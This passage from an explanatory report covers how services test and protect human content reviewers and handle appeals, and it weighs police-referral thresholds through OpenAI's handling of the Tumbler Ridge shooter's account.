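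Reviewers who can't see the score still know that a detector flagged the item. The invented app therefore mixes the allowed items it samples into the ordinary queue without labels, which also keeps reviewers from dismissing the whole sample out of habit. It doesn't add them to the 15-minute group, where speed matters more.

Planted test cases, whose correct answers the team already knows, measure how often reviewers catch harmful cases, which agreement with the machine can't measure. A reviewer in the invented app closes about 90 cases a shift. Two planted harmful cases per shift would take up about 2% of the reviewer's time and produce 40 tests in 20 shifts. If the reviewer catches 36 of the 40, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 77% to 96%. That range is too wide to rank individuals after a month, but the combined results for 66 reviewers would give a good estimate for the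 team.

Planted test cases have to resemble real ones, including routine ones, or reviewers will recognise them and be careful only with those. Some test cases also need to be harmless, because a reviewer who calls everything harmful would pass a test made up only of harmful cases. The software must keep test cases out of the incident counts and stop anyone from reporting a fictional patient in a test case to the police.

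A second reviewer catches fewer mistakes when the same cases mislead both reviewers. Suppose each reviewer is wrong in 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases. But if 5% of cases would mislead anyone, perhaps because the policy is ambiguous, both will be wrong in about 5%. Reviewing every flag twice would also take 131 reviewers, so the invented app uses double review only for closing accounts and contacting the police. The second reviewer doesn't see the first one's answer.

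A team can also track how often reviewers override the machine. If 15% of the invented app's flags are correct and reviewers suddenly uphold 60% of them, either the flags or the reviewing has changed. An expected rate doesn't show that reviewers are judging carefully, though, because someone who dismissed 85% of flags at random would produce about the same rate. Managers should use the override rate to decide where to look and never set it as a target, because reviewers would soon learn to meet it.

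Green's objection is therefore strongest against a team that adds reviewers and never tests them. If reviewers miss a third of the harmful planted cases, the team can block more items, train the reviewers or withdraw the feature. Without testing them, it has no basis for telling patients or regulators that human review makes the app safe.

### Protecting reviewers from harm

Reviewers read about suicide, abuse and violence for hours at a time. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress and other conditions. Responsibility for decisions can also weigh on them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that its investigators come to work knowing that a single decision could stay with them for life.

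A service can reduce reviewers' exposure to distressing material by blurring images and muting sound until the reviewer chooses to see or hear them, and by rotating people between difficult and ordinary queues. Reviewers should be able to hand over a case without giving a reason, and see a counsellor without their manager knowing. Quotas make all of this harder because breaks then count against reviewers. If the invented app limited staff on the medication screen to four hours of review a day, it would need 16 reviewers there instead of 11, and it should budget for the extra five from the start.

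Software can sometimes spare people from seeing known abuse images again. Hash matching, which compares a file with a list of such images, accounted for 12,614 of the 15,079 child-safety reports that Anthropic sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images not on these lists, which a person is more likely to have to view.

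### What Anthropic's appeal figures show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In the same period it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so about 10.6% of appeals succeeded.

The 10.6% figure can't be read as the share of all bans that were wrong, because appeals amounted to only about 3.5% of bans and the people who appealed weren't a random sample. Someone with a good case has more reason to appeal, while someone who set up hundreds of fake accounts may just open another. But some people with a good case will have given up or never understood what happened.

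| Assumption about bans that nobody appealed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| None were wrong | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| They were wrong as often as the appealed ones | About 1.2 million | 10.6% |

Neither assumption is likely to be right, and these figures also depend on every appeal decision being correct. Some of the appeals may concern bans from before January. To estimate the error rate among bans that nobody appealed, people need to review a random sample of them. If 20 of 1,000 turned out to be wrong, the rate would probably be between 1.3% and 3.1%.

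Someone other than the original reviewer should decide an appeal, and that person should be free to disagree with the original decision. OpenAI writes that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", which is unfortunate wording because an appeal should be able to change the outcome.

### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for calling the police

The hardest review decision is whether to tell the police about a user. OpenAI's staff faced it in June 2025, when an automated system detected an account in which the future Tumbler Ridge attacker described gun violence. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to law enforcement, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from OpenAI's vice-president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police. Its standard for doing so was an "imminent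 and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (Hindustan Times, *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities*), and the company said it had found no credible or imminent planning.

On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Six victims were at the school, and the other two, her mother and a younger brother, were at home. After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had opened a second ChatGPT account.

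Who made the decision is now in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on thirty complaints filed by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat and recommended alerting the police, but that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Kwon called it "absolutely false" that the team's head took part in the decision, and denied that public relations played any role. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

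A review record should list the recommendation and the final decision separately, each with a name, a time and a reason. If a manager overrules a reviewer, the reviewer's original judgement has to remain in the record. Otherwise, a company that followed its own process can't prove that it did.

There is a good argument that OpenAI should have referred the account to the police. The ban closed the account without stopping the person behind it, and OpenAI could no longer see what she was writing there. The police also had information that OpenAI lacked. They had a history of contact with her over her mental health, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. A referral would have let them consider that history alongside what OpenAI had seen, though nobody can show that it would have prevented the attack.

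Some employees had wanted more referrals before then. Mint, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that staff met in the summer of 2025 to work out criteria from about ten cases. Investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often than the usual 15 to 30 times a year. The legal team argued for more privacy, and the company pointed to the distress that unannounced police visits cause young people and their families.

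One of the cases involved a teenager in Texas who had ChatGPT role-play a shooting at his school and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and employees know of no violence by him since. The decision may still have been wrong, since he could have been dangerous and the company lucky. But the case shows that an alarming conversation can be weak evidence of what someone will do.

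Wrongful referrals do serious harm too. Besides the girl in Tennessee, Lurye describes a teenager who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some of these hospitalisations may have saved a life, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center said many children remember such examinations as traumatic.

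*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues against forcing companies to report more to police, because a duty to monitor what people write to chatbots and report anything suspicious could extend to email and stored documents. Geist would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it, and would require companies to publish their referral standards and yearly totals. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, also favours regulating chatbots, through risk assessments and independent enforcement, but warns that putting reporting first would raise privacy and constitutional concerns.

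Publishing a standard would help, but OpenAI's standard was also part of the problem, because reviewers who look for imminent planning may wait for details that a user has no reason to type into a chatbot. OpenAI has since accepted this. In the letter, O'Leary wrote that the criteria now allow for users who never mention the target, means or timing of an attack, and that mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of its automated thresholds.

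Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, replied that he had "not yet seen a detailed plan" for carrying out these promises (BetaKit, *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*). He then asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). A similar request to the invented app would take all 66 reviewers another year, and the text of most cleared cases would no longer be available. By April, Canada's AI Safety Institute had access to OpenAI's protocols and was preparing a report (meadowlakeNOW, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*).

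OpenAI has also added a step short of calling the police. Since July 2026, it has alerted parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if it deactivates the teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) summarizes the 30 October post in which OpenAI describes these alerts and claims to have made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September.

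At that rate, OpenAI would make more than 800 referrals a year, about 27 to 53 times the earlier figure of 15 to 30. The comparison is rough because the old figure comes from press reports and the new one from the company, and neither accounts for growth in the number of users. OpenAI doesn't break its figure down by place or outcome, so outsiders can't tell how many referrals involved someone planning an attack and how many led police to visit a family over a fantasy. The company plans to publish its first report on this work in early 2027, with anonymised examples. Data on the outcomes of its referrals would be the most useful figures it could include.
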